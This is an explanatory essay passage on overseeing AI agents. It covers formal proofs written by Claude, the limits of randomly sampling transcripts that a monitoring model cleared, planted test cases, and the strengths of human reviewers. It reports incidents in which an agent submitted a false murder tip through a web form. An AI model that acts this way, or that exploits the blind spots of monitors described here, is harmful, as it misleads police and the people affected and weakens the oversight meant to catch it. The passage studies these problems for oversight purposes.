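In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written formal proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Their announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, contrasts this with the seL4 operating system kernel, which took experts 20 person-years to verify. One of the proofs concerns a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, and shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error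 on any input up to a set size.

Machine-checked proof is an exception to the prediction that checking will decline as volume grows. A proof checker isn't subject to fatigue as a human reviewer is, so it examines the thousandth proof as thoroughly as the first, and each check takes very little compute.

However, a proof covers only the property it states. If it shows that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, the library could still crash on a larger input or calculate the wrong answer. Someone has to decide which properties matter and check that the formal statement expresses them.

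Much of what agents do has no formal rule to check it against. An engineer could prove that unemployment software compares a worker's wages with the threshold correctly, but in Georgia the wage data was often wrong. Writing a formal rule that allows every harmless web form submission but blocks a false murder tip would be even harder.

### What remains for human reviewers

When a model does the first reading, people could check a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. This works well for common errors but badly for very rare ones. If a random sample of *n* transcripts contains no missed incidents, the true rate of missed incidents is, with 95% confidence, below roughly

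3/*n*

Anthropic's first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. If people read a sample of 300 and found nothing the scan had missed, that would show only that it missed fewer than 1% of the transcripts it set aside, and 1% is 4.7 million. To show that it missed fewer than one in a million, people would have to read three million transcripts and find no misses. At five minutes each, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

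Planted cases are more practical. A developer could insert transcripts with many kinds of known problems, measure how many the model flags, and have people examine the ones it missed. This only tests for problems that somebody thought of. Anthropic did not anticipate these incidents in its tests before release, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

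People can also find out things that are not in the transcript. A reviewer could see from the log of the false tip that the model had submitted a form, but someone had to contact the police to learn that the police spam filter had caught it. The hotline workers in Allegheny County improved on a risk score partly because they could hear the caller. Human reviewers of agents will probably be most useful in the same way. They can phone the person who received the message, check whether the company in a supposed simulation exists, and tell whoever was harmed.
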